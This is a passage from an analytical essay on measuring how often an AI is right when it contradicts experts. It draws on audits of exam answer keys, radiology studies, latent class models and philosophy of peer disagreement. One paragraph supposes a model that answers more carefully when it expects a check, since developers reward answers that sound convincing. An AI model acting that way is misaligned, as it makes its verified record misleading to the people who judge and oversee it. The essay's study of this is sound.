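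We can estimate *q* from these scores if we assume that the model would have given the same answers to the original wording. GPT-5.2 contradicted the original key on about 67% of questions. Its score rose by 10 percentage points, so on at least 10% of all questions it contradicted the original key and matched the revised one. This share cannot exceed 14%, because the model got about half of the changed questions right, and those made up about 26% of the total. Its *q* against the original key was therefore between 10/67 and 14/67, or about 15% to 21%.

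This estimate is probably too low, because the 689 uncertain questions keep their original answers and the model is marked wrong whenever it contradicts one. Many of these questions are in physics, where reviewers could not settle whether the answer was right for about two thirds or more of the questions that did not pass the first check. However, the experts could see models' answers when they decided on revisions, which may have raised the estimate.

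GPT-5.2 is also a weaker model than GPT-5.6-Sol, and a model's *q* against a fixed key rises quickly as the model improves. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 keys are wrong, that the model is equally accurate whether or not the key is wrong, and that it never repeats the key's mistakes:

| Model's true accuracy | Model right, key wrong | Both wrong | Key right, model wrong | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 80 | 420 | 14% |
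| 80% | 128 | 32 | 168 | 39% |
| 95% | 152 | 8 | 42 | 75% |

The answer key is the same in every row, but the better model makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of its disagreements with the key comes from errors in the key.

#### Medical exam questions and GPQA

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of a medical exam that twelve models had taken. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw each question and its answer key but not the models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every key that Claude rejected.

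On 94 questions, none of the twelve models chose the official answer, and at least eight chose the same alternative. The second reviewer also rejected the official answer on 59 of these (63%) and independently chose the models' shared answer on 45, so *q* for that answer was about 48% according to the reviewer. On the other 14 questions where the reviewer rejected the official answer, the question might have been ambiguous or a third answer might have been better.

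The audit mixed in 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly. The published totals imply that the reviewers rejected the answer keys to at most 6 of these, compared with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with one another. The reviewers were therefore not rejecting keys indiscriminately. But the audit relied on AI, which may share the twelve models' mistakes, so the 48% remains an estimate until clinicians check the flagged questions.

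The available evidence does not produce a *q* for GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 165 of its hardest questions and identified 6 on which the stronger models tended to agree on an answer other than the official one. The paper treats the official answers as correct, because two experts had validated each question and non-experts can't judge them. It attributes the 6 cases to wrong options designed to look plausible. But a wrong official answer would produce the same pattern, with weak models guessing and strong ones agreeing on the right answer. Specialists would have to work through the 6 questions to determine which explanation is correct.

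### Refuted conjectures

Mathematics has the best reference standard of any field because a proof settles a dispute regardless of what anyone believed. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, and a computer checked the proof. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had relied on the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to argue that many other problems are hard. Ansari and colleagues cite other recent examples, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

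In each of these cases the AI was right, but we can't conclude that it is right whenever it contradicts mathematicians. A refutation becomes news only once it has a valid proof, so a list of refutations has a *q* of 100% by construction. The list leaves out the conjectures that a model wrongly called false.

Those are hard to count because a disputed conjecture can stay open. Suppose an AI declares 50 widely believed conjectures false and proves 5 of them false, while mathematicians later prove 3 of the others true. Its *q* is then at least 5 in 50 and at most 47 in 50, because the remaining 42 are still open. Finding a flaw in the AI's disproof of one of these wouldn't settle it, since the conjecture may still be false. Ansari and colleagues report that AI agents failed to fully solve any of several open problems in theoretical physics, but an agent doesn't contradict experts merely by finding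 no solution.

The experts' opinions are also missing from the record. Researchers took the Exponential Time Hypothesis seriously enough to build on it, but that doesn't show how many thought it was true or how confident they were. A usable study would start with a fixed list of open conjectures, ask specialists and an AI for a verdict on each, and then wait for proofs. Even then, it would measure *q* only for the conjectures that somebody settles, which are probably easier than the rest.

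### Why the figures range so widely

| Source | Whom the AI contradicted | Disagreements checked | Share in which the AI was right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauling and colleagues | At least five of seven radiologists | 86 | 12% | Other radiologists set the truth from X-rays |
| Zhai and colleagues | Answer key, all subjects | Calculated from scores | About 15–21% | Uncertain keys count as correct |
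| Parpaleix and colleagues | One emergency doctor | 349 | 44% | Nobody rechecked most of the AI's losses |
| *From Small to Large* | Medical exam key | 94 | 48% | An AI judged the disputes |
| Wilde and colleagues | Fact-checkers | Over 200 | At most 60% | Ambiguous claims count for the AI |
| Rashidian and colleagues | Diabetes codes | 64 | 81% | Only cases where the model was confident |
| Ansari and colleagues | Physics answer key | 94 | At most 91% | Defective questions count for the AI |

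The results from earlier sections fall across the same range. They were 62% for the people and machines in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, 55% to 67% for the radiologists in Singapore, and a minimum of 1% for the warnings that only the AI raised in ScreenTrustCAD.

The percentages in the table depend heavily on which cases one counts, so they don't rank fields or show that AI is weak in radiology and strong in physics. In the emergency X-ray study, one program and one group of patients give 17%, 44%, 77% or 90%, depending on whether one counts the AI's alarms, all disagreements, the doctors' alarms or only the doctors' mistakes. Those figures cover almost the whole range of the table.

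Much of the remaining variation comes from who or what the AI contradicted. A majority of seven radiologists is far more reliable than one emergency doctor, and a doctor who has just studied an X-ray is more reliable than a code in a billing record. In the study of brittle bones, the requirement that five radiologists oppose the AI probably lowered *q* from about 37% to 12%. The patients also matter. In an earlier study that Pauling and colleagues cite, the same company's software was about 90% accurate in adults, but it was only 75% accurate on examinations of these children, whose bones look unusual after repeated fractures.

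The figures are high in good part because of how the studies chose and judged cases. The diabetes study sampled the model's most confident answers. The headline figures in NewsBench and the physics audit count as successes some disputes in which the AI found a problem but was not necessarily right. If half of NewsBench's successes were ambiguous, its figure would fall from 60% to 30%, or to 43% if we left the ambiguous cases out of the total. The physics figure would fall from 91% to 84% if half of the 86 defective questions had no single answer and we left them out.

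Studies with similar designs can give similar results. Parpaleix et al. and Gurabi et al. both compared X-ray software with individual doctors' routine readings in ordinary hospital work, and their counts give a *q* of 44% and 45%. In both studies, the independence formula would have predicted the result from the two accuracies alone. This is encouraging for anyone who has to estimate *q* without measuring it directly, but two studies of similar software are limited evidence.

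No source in the table both compares a current general-purpose model with identified specialists who answered the same questions blind and settles their disagreements by proof, physical test or outcome. The studies that clearly identify the experts mostly used older, specialized software, while those with recent models used answer keys or AI judges. For the models people now consult most, the best direct evidence about disagreements with experts therefore comes from exams, where the "expert" may have spent only a few minutes on the question.

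## Estimating the figure when the truth cannot be established

Every method so far requires finding out who was right in at least some disputes, but for many questions nobody can. A historian and an AI may disagree about who wrote an unsigned letter, or a doctor and an AI may give different diagnoses for a patient who died and had no autopsy. Researchers then have only the answers themselves and what they have learned from disputes that could be checked.

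### What disagreement alone proves

If an AI and an expert give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the disagreement rate:

(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*) ≥ *d*.

If an AI and an expert disagree in 20% of cases, their error rates must average at least 10%. But the errors could all be the AI's or all the expert's, so *q*, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, could still be anything from 0 to 100%. Agreement proves even less, since two parties who always agree could both be wrong every time.

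An upper limit on one side's error rate, obtained from another source, helps narrow the estimate. The AI can be right in a dispute only if the expert is wrong, so *q*, the share of disputes in which the AI is right, is at most (1 − *h*)/*d*, the expert's error rate divided by the rate of disagreement. For example, if we are confident that an expert is wrong in no more than 3% of cases, and the AI contradicts that expert in 12%, the AI is right in at most a quarter of the disputes.

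*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm. The user chooses a minimum accuracy that both parties should reach on each possible answer. A program then checks, for every possible tally of the correct answers, whether both parties could reach that minimum, given how often each gave each answer. If no tally allows it, at least one party must fall short, and the alarm goes off.

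Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The creators of the MT-Bench benchmark and the model GPT-4 each judged which answer in a pair was better, or called it a tie. The creators chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. If the first answer was really better in 6 pairs and the second in 15, with 4 ties, both judges could be right at least two thirds of the time on each of the three kinds of pair. No other combination allows a higher figure, so an alarm set above 67% would go off. Corrada-Emmanuel reports this limit as 46%, which is too low.

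The alarm would not show which judge was wrong, and it would miss cases where both made the same error. The paper lists a vote of other human experts on each pair. By that standard, the creators and GPT-4 were both wrong in 5 of the 14 pairs on which they agreed. In the 11 disagreements, GPT-4 was right 3 times, the creators were right 5 times and both were wrong 3 times. The two therefore made 24 errors between them by the experts' vote, but the disagreements alone would show only that they made at least 11.

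Such limits are still useful for judging an answer key. MT-Bench's human experts agree with one another about 80% of the time, so if the questions have right answers, the experts are wrong at least 10% of the time on average. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that anyone who publishes an answer key written by disagreeing experts should report a limit of this kind.

### Estimating accuracy from three answerers

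With at least three answerers, we can estimate more by making an assumption about their errors. Statisticians do this with latent class models, which rely on the idea that accurate answerers agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do, because they more often give the true answer. The latent, or hidden, class is the true answer.

Suppose an AI and two experts, A and B, answer the same yes-or-no questions. Assume that their errors are independent and that each is equally likely to err whether the true answer is yes or no. The AI and Expert A agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). Let *c* be twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1. A little algebra then gives

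*c*(AI, A) = (2*a* − 1)(2*h* − 1).

The other two pairs have equations of the same form. Multiplying the AI's two values of *c* and dividing by the experts' value removes both experts' accuracies:

(2*a* − 1)² = *c*(AI, A) × *c*(AI, B) / *c*(A, B).

For example, suppose these are the agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement rate | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Expert A | 86% | 0.72 |
| AI and Expert B | 81.5% | 0.63 |
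| Expert A and Expert B | 78% | 0.56 |

The formula gives 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81. The square root is 0.9, so the AI is 95% accurate. The same calculation gives accuracies of 90% for Expert A and 85% for Expert B. Since the AI and Expert A disagree in 14% of cases, we can calculate, without knowing any true answers, that the AI is right in 68% of those disputes (*q* = 0.68).

The square root could also be −0.9. Accuracies of 5%, 10% and 15% would produce exactly the same agreement rates, so we must also assume that the answerers are right more often than wrong.

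People often make one kind of error more than the other, so the general version of the method estimates two error rates for each answerer, along with the share of questions whose true answer is yes. With three answerers, that makes seven unknowns. Three answerers can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so seven of them are independent, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

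Researchers with only two answerers can sometimes make up for the missing third by using two groups of cases. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses 411 American trials from the 1950s for burglary or auto theft, in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. An earlier analysis assumed that the share of guilty defendants differed between the two crimes but that judges' and juries' error rates did not. It estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges 1%. It also estimated that judges never convicted an innocent defendant, but with a standard error of 40 percentage points. The analysis therefore gave almost no information about the error rate that matters most when a jury acquits someone the judge would have convicted.

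### How shared errors mislead the method

Now suppose that Experts A and B trained at the same school and share some mistakes. They are still 90% and 85% accurate, but both are wrong on 5% of questions instead of 1.5%, so they agree 85% of the time instead of 78%. Nothing about the AI has changed, and it still agrees with each expert as often as before. The method gives quite different results:

| | Experts' errors independent | Experts share errors |
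|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the experts | 78% | 85% |
| Estimated accuracy of the AI | 95% | 90% |
| Estimated accuracy of Expert A | 90% | 95% |
| Estimated *q* against Expert A | 68% | 34% |

The true *q* is 68% in both columns, but the estimate falls by half because the method treats the experts' extra agreement as evidence of their accuracy.

Dividing the equation for the AI by the one for Expert A shows why this happens:

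(2*a* − 1)/(2*h* − 1) = *c*(AI, B)/*c*(A, B).

The method therefore ranks the AI above Expert A exactly when Expert B agrees more often with the AI than with Expert A. If Expert B shares Expert A's mistakes, the comparison will favor Expert A. If the AI had instead picked up mistakes from Expert B's writings, so that the AI and Expert B agreed 85% of the time, the estimate of *q* would rise to 84%.

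#### What happens with real data

Spencer reprints results for three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true condition was known. The method, which assumed that the tests' errors were independent, estimated that one test wrongly flagged 13% of people with normal hearing, when it actually flagged 40%. It underestimated both false positives and false negatives for all three tests. Spencer explains that such a model in effect constructs whatever hidden category makes the tests' errors smallest, which may not be the condition the tests were meant to detect.

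*Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* (Keter, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem with AI. The study used six indicators of tuberculosis for 4,976 people in rural South Africa: two laboratory tests of sputum, whether the person had symptoms, and three readings of the same chest X-ray, one by a radiologist and two by different versions of an AI program. A model that assumed independent errors estimated that 18.6% of these people had tuberculosis, although the laboratory tests were positive in only 1.5%. The three X-ray readings agreed so often that the model more or less equated having an abnormal X-ray with having the disease. When the researchers allowed for shared errors, the estimate fell to 1.1%, and the estimated share of people without tuberculosis whom the newer AI correctly cleared fell from 98% to 83%.

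These figures also imply a value of *q* for disputes in which the AI reported a problem and the radiologist saw nothing abnormal. Under the independence model, such disputes occurred for about 2.6% of people, and the AI was right in about 60% of them. Under the other model, the radiologist missed tuberculosis in about 0.2% of people. If the 2.6% estimate is roughly correct, the AI was then right in at most 7% of these disputes.

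The method can still be useful. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence is much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. A researcher whose only alternative is to count every contradiction of an expert as an AI error may well prefer a latent class estimate. But the researcher needs a reason to believe that the errors are independent, such as answerers who use different kinds of evidence.

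### Which data reveal shared errors

The agreement rates among three answerers are not enough to detect shared errors, because the formula usually gives three accuracies that fit those rates exactly. The only warning would be an impossible result, such as an accuracy above 100%.

A fourth answerer provides a partial test. There are then six agreement rates and only four accuracies to explain them, so independent errors will not fit every set of rates. Suppose we add a second AI that is 90% accurate and makes independent errors. It agrees with the first AI 86% of the time, with Expert A 82% and with Expert B 78%. With the experts agreeing 85% of the time, no four accuracies fit all six rates, so somebody must share errors. But there are two ways to explain the mismatch:

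| | Experts share errors | AIs share errors |
|---|---|---|
| First AI's accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Second AI's accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Expert A's accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Expert B's accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| *q* for the first AI against Expert A | 68% | 34% |

Both explanations fit all six agreement rates perfectly, but they differ on who is usually right. Collecting more questions would not help to choose between them.

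In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) measured how often the usual checks identify which tests share errors. They simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which shared errors. The most common check flagged the correct pair 12% of the time and the other two tests, whose errors were independent, 65% of the time. It found no problem in about a quarter of datasets.

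Having more answerers is of limited help. According to *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, it is generally almost impossible to tell from the answers which pattern of shared errors is correct, although the choice affects the estimates. For example, one of Keter and colleagues' models, which allowed for shared errors only among people with tuberculosis, fitted their data nearly as well as their preferred model (5,025 against 5,017 on a scale where lower is better). It put the disease rate at 20.5%, compared with 1.1% under the preferred model.

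Adding more AIs contributes little independent evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompts or training runs did not remove the shared errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that one model's repeated answers to the same question are strongly correlated, so they can't be counted as separate answerers either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that some of this overlap may come from question difficulty alone, but the overlap makes the formula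 invalid either way.

All these studies needed an answer key to count shared errors. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that this need is unavoidable if several AIs receive each case through a shared representation. No pattern in their answers can then distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, however many AIs there are.

Checking a random sample of answers solves most of the problem. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated three AI judges and gradually increased the overlap in their errors. Without any true answers, the average error of the estimates grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When humans checked a random 10% of cases, it stayed at or below 1 point. Anyone who can check even a few disputes at random should do so before relying on a latent class model.

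#### Setting limits without assuming independence

If nobody can check any disputes, information about judges from elsewhere can still give a range. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show that a panel of AIs reveals nothing about how common a property is if their errors can depend on one another in any way. But they also derive limits for cases where earlier tests show that a judge reaches some minimum accuracy. We can apply these to disputes. Let *s* again be the share of verdicts for the AI, and suppose judges back the AI in at least a share *u* of the disputes where it is right and reject it in at least a share *v* of those where it is wrong. Then

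(*s* + *v* − 1)/*v* ≤ *q* ≤ *s*/*u*.

If judges side with the AI in 64% of disputes, and are right at least 80% of the time both when the AI is right and when the expert is, then *q*, the share of disputes in which the AI is right, is between 55% and 80%. This range holds even if the judges tend to make the same errors as the AI or the experts, as long as the 80% minimum holds for these disputes. That is hard to guarantee if researchers measured the judges' accuracy on other disputes.

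### Applying a result from checkable disputes

The most common way to deal with uncheckable disputes is to assume that they resemble the checkable ones. If the AI was right in 70% of the disputes that somebody checked, it seems reasonable to expect about 70% in the rest. The inference needs these premises:

1. The uncheckable disputes are about as difficult, for the AI and for the experts.
2. Both sides' errors have the same sources as before.
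3. The AI answers in the same way whether or not anyone can check it.

How plausible the three premises are depends largely on why the truth is missing. If a laboratory lost some samples by accident, disputes about those samples should resemble the other disputes, so all three premises are safe to assume. If no laboratory test exists for the condition, each premise has to be justified separately.

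#### Similar difficulty

Some evidence suggests that results carry over between similar settings. At different hospitals, the two studies of X-ray software described earlier found a *q* of 44% and 45%. In the tuberculosis study, the newer AI detected an estimated 80% to 84% of cases in every age group, though with wide margins of error.

But the same AI correctly cleared 96% of healthy people under 30 and only 70% of those aged 70 or over. The radiologist's figure fell from 87% to 56% between the same age groups. A *q* measured in young adults would therefore be a poor guide to disputes about older patients. Ameur and colleagues cite an even larger drop for AI judges that decide whether AI agents have completed a task. Three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

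The checked and uncheckable disputes can differ in difficulty if researchers can record what makes a dispute difficult and reweight the results, as in the earlier examples. Suppose the AI was right in 80% of the easy checked disputes and 50% of the hard ones. If only a fifth of the uncheckable disputes are easy, the estimate for them is 56%.

This works only for kinds of dispute that somebody has checked. Ameur and colleagues simulated attempts at tasks and sorted them into 48 kinds by length, subject and use of tools. The kinds with enough examples of success and failure made up only 21% of the attempts they wanted to evaluate when 600 attempts had been checked, and 80% when 4,800 had been.

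For the remaining kinds, they recommend reporting a range. In one of their examples, these kinds made up 20% of cases, and successes among the other kinds made up 44.5% of all cases. The overall success rate therefore had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%, and the actual rate was 52.5%. Applying what they knew about short attempts to the long ones gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

#### Similar sources of error

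An AI can also make new kinds of mistake on uncheckable questions, even when they are no harder than checkable ones. In the tuberculosis study, old infections and other lung diseases left marks on X-rays that could mislead both the radiologist and the AI. Measuring *q* where such marks are rare would tell us little about disputes where they are common.

Feedback is probably the most important difference. A surgeon who removes a suspected tumor soon learns whether it was cancer, and developers can train a model on the same results. A historian who misattributes an unsigned letter may never find out, and the mistake can survive for generations in the books an AI learns from. An AI that repeats the historians' mistakes will probably have a lower *q* than on checkable questions, as in the earlier example of a field whose experts share the same errors. But experts who never receive corrections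 may also be less accurate, and an AI that avoids some of their mistakes would have a higher *q*. Without more information about the field, we can't say which effect is larger.

#### The same behavior when nobody can check

This premise is easy to defend when the AI has no information about whether a check will follow. If it is given only a photograph of a mole, its answer can't depend on whether a doctor later orders a biopsy.

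A model can sometimes tell from a question whether its answer can be checked, since a sum has a verifiable answer and a question about a lost manuscript does not. It may have learned to treat the two kinds of question differently without intending to deceive, because developers can reward correct answers only where they know them. For other questions, they have to rely on people's opinions, which may reward answers that sound convincing. If a model deliberately took more care when it expected a check, its record in checkable disputes would be no evidence of how often it is right in the others.

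Experts may also behave differently in a study than in their normal work. The radiologists described earlier flagged far more of the same mammograms in a study than in routine screening.

### Testing whether the result carries over

Nobody can test the premises directly on a dispute that will never have an answer, but some partial tests can expose a bad inference.

The simplest way to test a transferred *q* is to treat some checkable disputes as if they were uncheckable. Researchers set aside one kind of dispute, such as those from one hospital, predict its *q* from all the others, and compare the prediction with the verdicts. Repeating this for each kind shows how large the errors tend to be. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis that did this for AI judges of agents' work, leaving out one agent at a time. The estimated success rates ranged from 10 percentage points too high to 19 too low.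 A researcher who found errors of that size should report a transferred *q* of 70% only with a margin at least as wide.

Researchers can also hide questions with known answers among the uncheckable ones. Neither the AI nor the experts can have access to the answers, which could be unpublished laboratory results, for example, and the questions must look like the rest. To test the third premise, researchers could tell the AI that someone will check a random half of these questions and that nobody can check the other half. Detecting a fall in *q* from 70% to 55% would take about 160 disputes in each half. Researchers should also ask another model to pick out the hidden questions. If that model does better than chance, the AI could have recognized them too, and its good results on them would prove little. Even a perfect test covers only questions whose answers somebody knows.

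Some disputes become checkable if researchers wait. They can record both sides' answers now and see whether *q* changes as slower outcomes arrive. Suppose an AI and experts disagree about 200 forecasts:

| When the outcome became known | Disputes | AI right | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Second year | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Third year | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Not yet | 80 | ? | ? |

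The AI was right in 74 of the 120 settled disputes, or 62%. Applying that figure to the 80 unsettled disputes would ignore the downward trend. If the AI is right in half of them, *q* for all 200 is 57%, and if the decline continues, *q* will be lower still. Without any assumption about the unsettled disputes, *q* could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. With only 30 to 50 disputes a year, the trend could be due to chance, so the researchers would be wise to report the full range until more disputes are settled.

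## Using the figure in a single disagreement

A measured *q* summarizes many disagreements, but a doctor usually has to settle one. If a hospital's AI was right in 30% of its past disagreements with radiologists, 30% is a reasonable first estimate for the next one. But in that case the AI may be unusually confident, or the radiologist may know about an old injury. Someone has to decide which such details should change the estimate, and how high the estimate must be before it makes sense to follow the AI.

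### A rule for responding to disagreement

Philosophers have worked on the same problem for disagreements between people. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) proposes that when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement that arose in these circumstances. If you know that a friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have expected her to be wrong in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, then when you disagree on a hot day you should be 80% confident that she is wrong. If you thought the question through before you met her, you can still apply the rule by asking what you would expect if you set that reasoning aside.

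Under this rule, when the AI and the expert disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI's chance of being right is *q* for disagreements of that kind, and the expert's is 1 − *q*. Elga doesn't try to explain how to judge an adviser's ability, because the answer differs so much between subjects. A measured *q* provides that judgment for one adviser on one kind of question.

Many philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally intelligent, careful and familiar with the evidence. Elga instead says you count someone as a peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken when you disagree. By this definition, an AI is an expert's peer when *q* is 50%, whatever its overall accuracy. The rule also covers advisers who are better or worse than a peer.

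He defends the rule by arguing that any other policy would let people become confident of their own superiority without checking anything. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider a peer, judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own judgment whenever you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you could conclude that you had been right about 70 times and she about 30. You would have strong evidence that you were the better judge, although you had only compared her answers with yours. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. An expert who assumes in each dispute that the AI is probably wrong, and then cites those disputes as proof that it is unreliable, is also bootstrapping. Scoring an AI against the expert's own answer key has the same flaw.

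### The restaurant bill

The rule seems to fail when one answer is ridiculous. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a modest dinner. One gets $28 and the other gets $280. It would be strange for the first friend to think that both answers were equally likely to be right.

Elga replies that, besides learning that they disagree, she has learned that her friend's answer strikes her as absurd. Before doing the sum, she would have expected to be right in most disagreements where that happened, so the rule lets her favor $28. But if her friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each of them has been wrong in about half of such standoffs, she should go back to 50%.

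The same test applies to an expert who finds an AI's answer absurd. If a radiologist has found 40 answers absurd and 36 of them proved wrong, *q* for such answers is about 10%. A radiologist who has never kept count shouldn't assume that their reaction is that reliable, since a correct answer that contradicts a common mistake may also seem absurd at first.

### Choosing the comparison group

In practice, applying the rule means finding a group of checked disagreements that resemble the present one. Four features usually matter most:

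- **The field and the type of question.** A record on wrist fractures may not apply to rib fractures, and the version of the AI and the kind of expert should match too.
- **The direction.** With the Singapore results adjusted for screening, the AI was right in about 1% of the disputes in which it alone reported cancer and 98% of those in which only the consultant did.
- **How confident each side was** before it learned of the disagreement.
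- **How many experts are on each side.** Using past disputes with the same split avoids having to assume that the experts' errors are independent.

#### A close match or enough cases

Each feature used to narrow the group of past disagreements makes the group more like the present case but leaves fewer disagreements to count. Suppose a hospital has 400 checked disagreements about fractures. Today the AI reports a fracture with high confidence, and three radiologists disagree.

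| Past disagreements | Number | AI right | *q* | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 200 | 50% | 45–55% |
| Only the AI reports a fracture | 160 | 48 | 30% | 23–37% |
| The same, with high confidence | 40 | 22 | 55% | 40–70% |
| The same, against three radiologists | 5 | 4 | 80% | 28–99% |

The last group matches today's case best, but five disagreements are too few to show much. They seem to show that the AI is more likely to be right when more radiologists oppose it, but that pattern is probably a coincidence.

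A common compromise is to pull the figure for the small group toward the figure for the next larger one. If the AI was right in *r* of *n* disagreements in the small group, and *Q* is the figure for the larger group, the combined estimate is

(*r* + *kQ*)/(*n* + *k*).

Here *k* is the weight given to the larger group's figure, measured in cases. With *k* at 20, the estimate for today's case is (4 + 20 × 0.55)/25, or 60%. That value of *k* is suitable if the true figures for small groups typically differ from *Q* by about 11 percentage points. If they differ less, *k* should be larger. As the small group grows, its own record has more influence on the estimate.

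The hospital should choose the features before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, a radiologist who wants to overrule the AI can cite the 30%, while the company that sells the AI can cite the 55%.

#### What may not define the group

Suppose the radiologist says, "This is a case where the AI has mistaken a blood vessel for a fracture." The AI was wrong in every past case that fits this description, because the description includes the AI's mistake. The radiologist would get a *q* of zero by assuming the answer to the dispute.

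Elga therefore excludes the detailed reasoning about the disputed question from the circumstances. When two people disagree about a multiplication, the circumstances can include how much coffee each has drunk, how much scratch paper they had and whether the problem requires a lot of carrying, but not the steps that led one of them to an answer. Weatherson (2013) notes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that the rule would never apply to anybody if we could disqualify anyone who rejects reasoning we find compelling.

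The radiologist could instead use "cases where the AI marked a spot next to a blood vessel." A third person can check whether the spot is next to a vessel without deciding whether there is a fracture. If the AI was right in only 8% of such cases on record, that supports the radiologist's suspicion.

### When the reasoning itself can be checked

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that a rule like this makes the evidence irrelevant once both people have formed an opinion. In his example, two peers study the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in a claim. One becomes 80% confident and the other 20%. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both end up at 50%, and those two opinions would lead to 50% whatever the evidence supported.

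His alternative, the Total Evidence View, counts both the original evidence and the fact that others disagree. He imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues, who each reject it independently. She should become less confident, even though the proof is correct, because she could have made a mistake without noticing. But a correct proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's rejection shouldn't cancel it. As more independent peers reject it, their opinions together count for more, and with enough of them the original evidence hardly matters.

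Kelly also explains the restaurant bill differently. In his version the answers are $43 and $450. Because $450 is more than the whole table owes, we can reject it without asking how often people with absurd answers have been right.

Someone who reasons badly can feel just as sure as someone who reasons well. Kelly accepts this, but argues that a person who has understood the evidence is usually better justified in trusting their judgment than a person who has misunderstood it. This may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital manager who can't tell who has understood the evidence. For that situation his advice is close to Elga's. When we know that two people are about equally reliable but not how they reached their answers, he thinks we should treat the answers equally until we learn more. He also accepts a forecaster's prediction of rain as evidence because of her record.

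The difference between the two views therefore matters most when somebody can examine the reasoning. A program that gives only a probability for a fracture leaves little to examine, while a language model may give a calculation, a source or a proof. A researcher can check these and use the result to update *q*. Suppose *q* is 30%, so the odds that the AI is right are 3 to 7, and an independent librarian looks up the source that the AI cited. In past disputes, such a check supported the AI in 60% of the cases where it was right and 10% of those where it was wrong. If the check supports the AI, the odds are multiplied by 6, to 18 to 7, which is a 72% chance that the AI is right. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 16%.

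How far to move depends on how often the check is wrong. Computer verification of a proof, as with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is almost never wrong, so *q* becomes irrelevant. Whether a reader finds an explanation convincing is a much weaker check. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had the correct answer usually gave it up if they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one.

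Weatherson raises a more abstract objection, that a rule requiring equal weight for peers undermines itself. Philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about whether the rule is correct, so anyone who follows it should be only 50% confident in it. Suppose two peers put the chance that a baseball player will appear at 70% and 30%, and the evidence supports 70%. The rule yields 50%, but someone who gives it half weight and otherwise follows the evidence would say 60%. Philosophers who reject the rule would reject that compromise too, and each new round of splitting the difference would leave less confidence in the rule. Weatherson later concluded that this counts against one motivation for the rule and not against the rule itself. The objection doesn't undermine the use of a measured *q*, which relies on a count of past results and would be reasonable even without a general rule for peers.

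### When the expert knows something the AI did not

The expert may have examined the patient, while the AI saw only an image. Elga discusses a similar case, in which a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5% without knowing that you have been seeding the clouds. If you trust her judgment, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5%.

An expert using a language model can often find this out by adding the missing fact and asking again in a new session, without revealing their own conclusion. If the AI changes its answer, the dispute may be over. If it doesn't, the case now belongs with past disagreements in which both sides had the information.

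Many image programs can't use such facts. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chest X-rays. A cloudy area may be pus from pneumonia or blood from a cancer, and a patient with no cough is more likely to have cancer than one with a persistent cough. In the paper's experiment, the AI was given only the X-ray. Giving radiologists the patient's history as well brought their assessments 4% closer to those of a panel of specialists.

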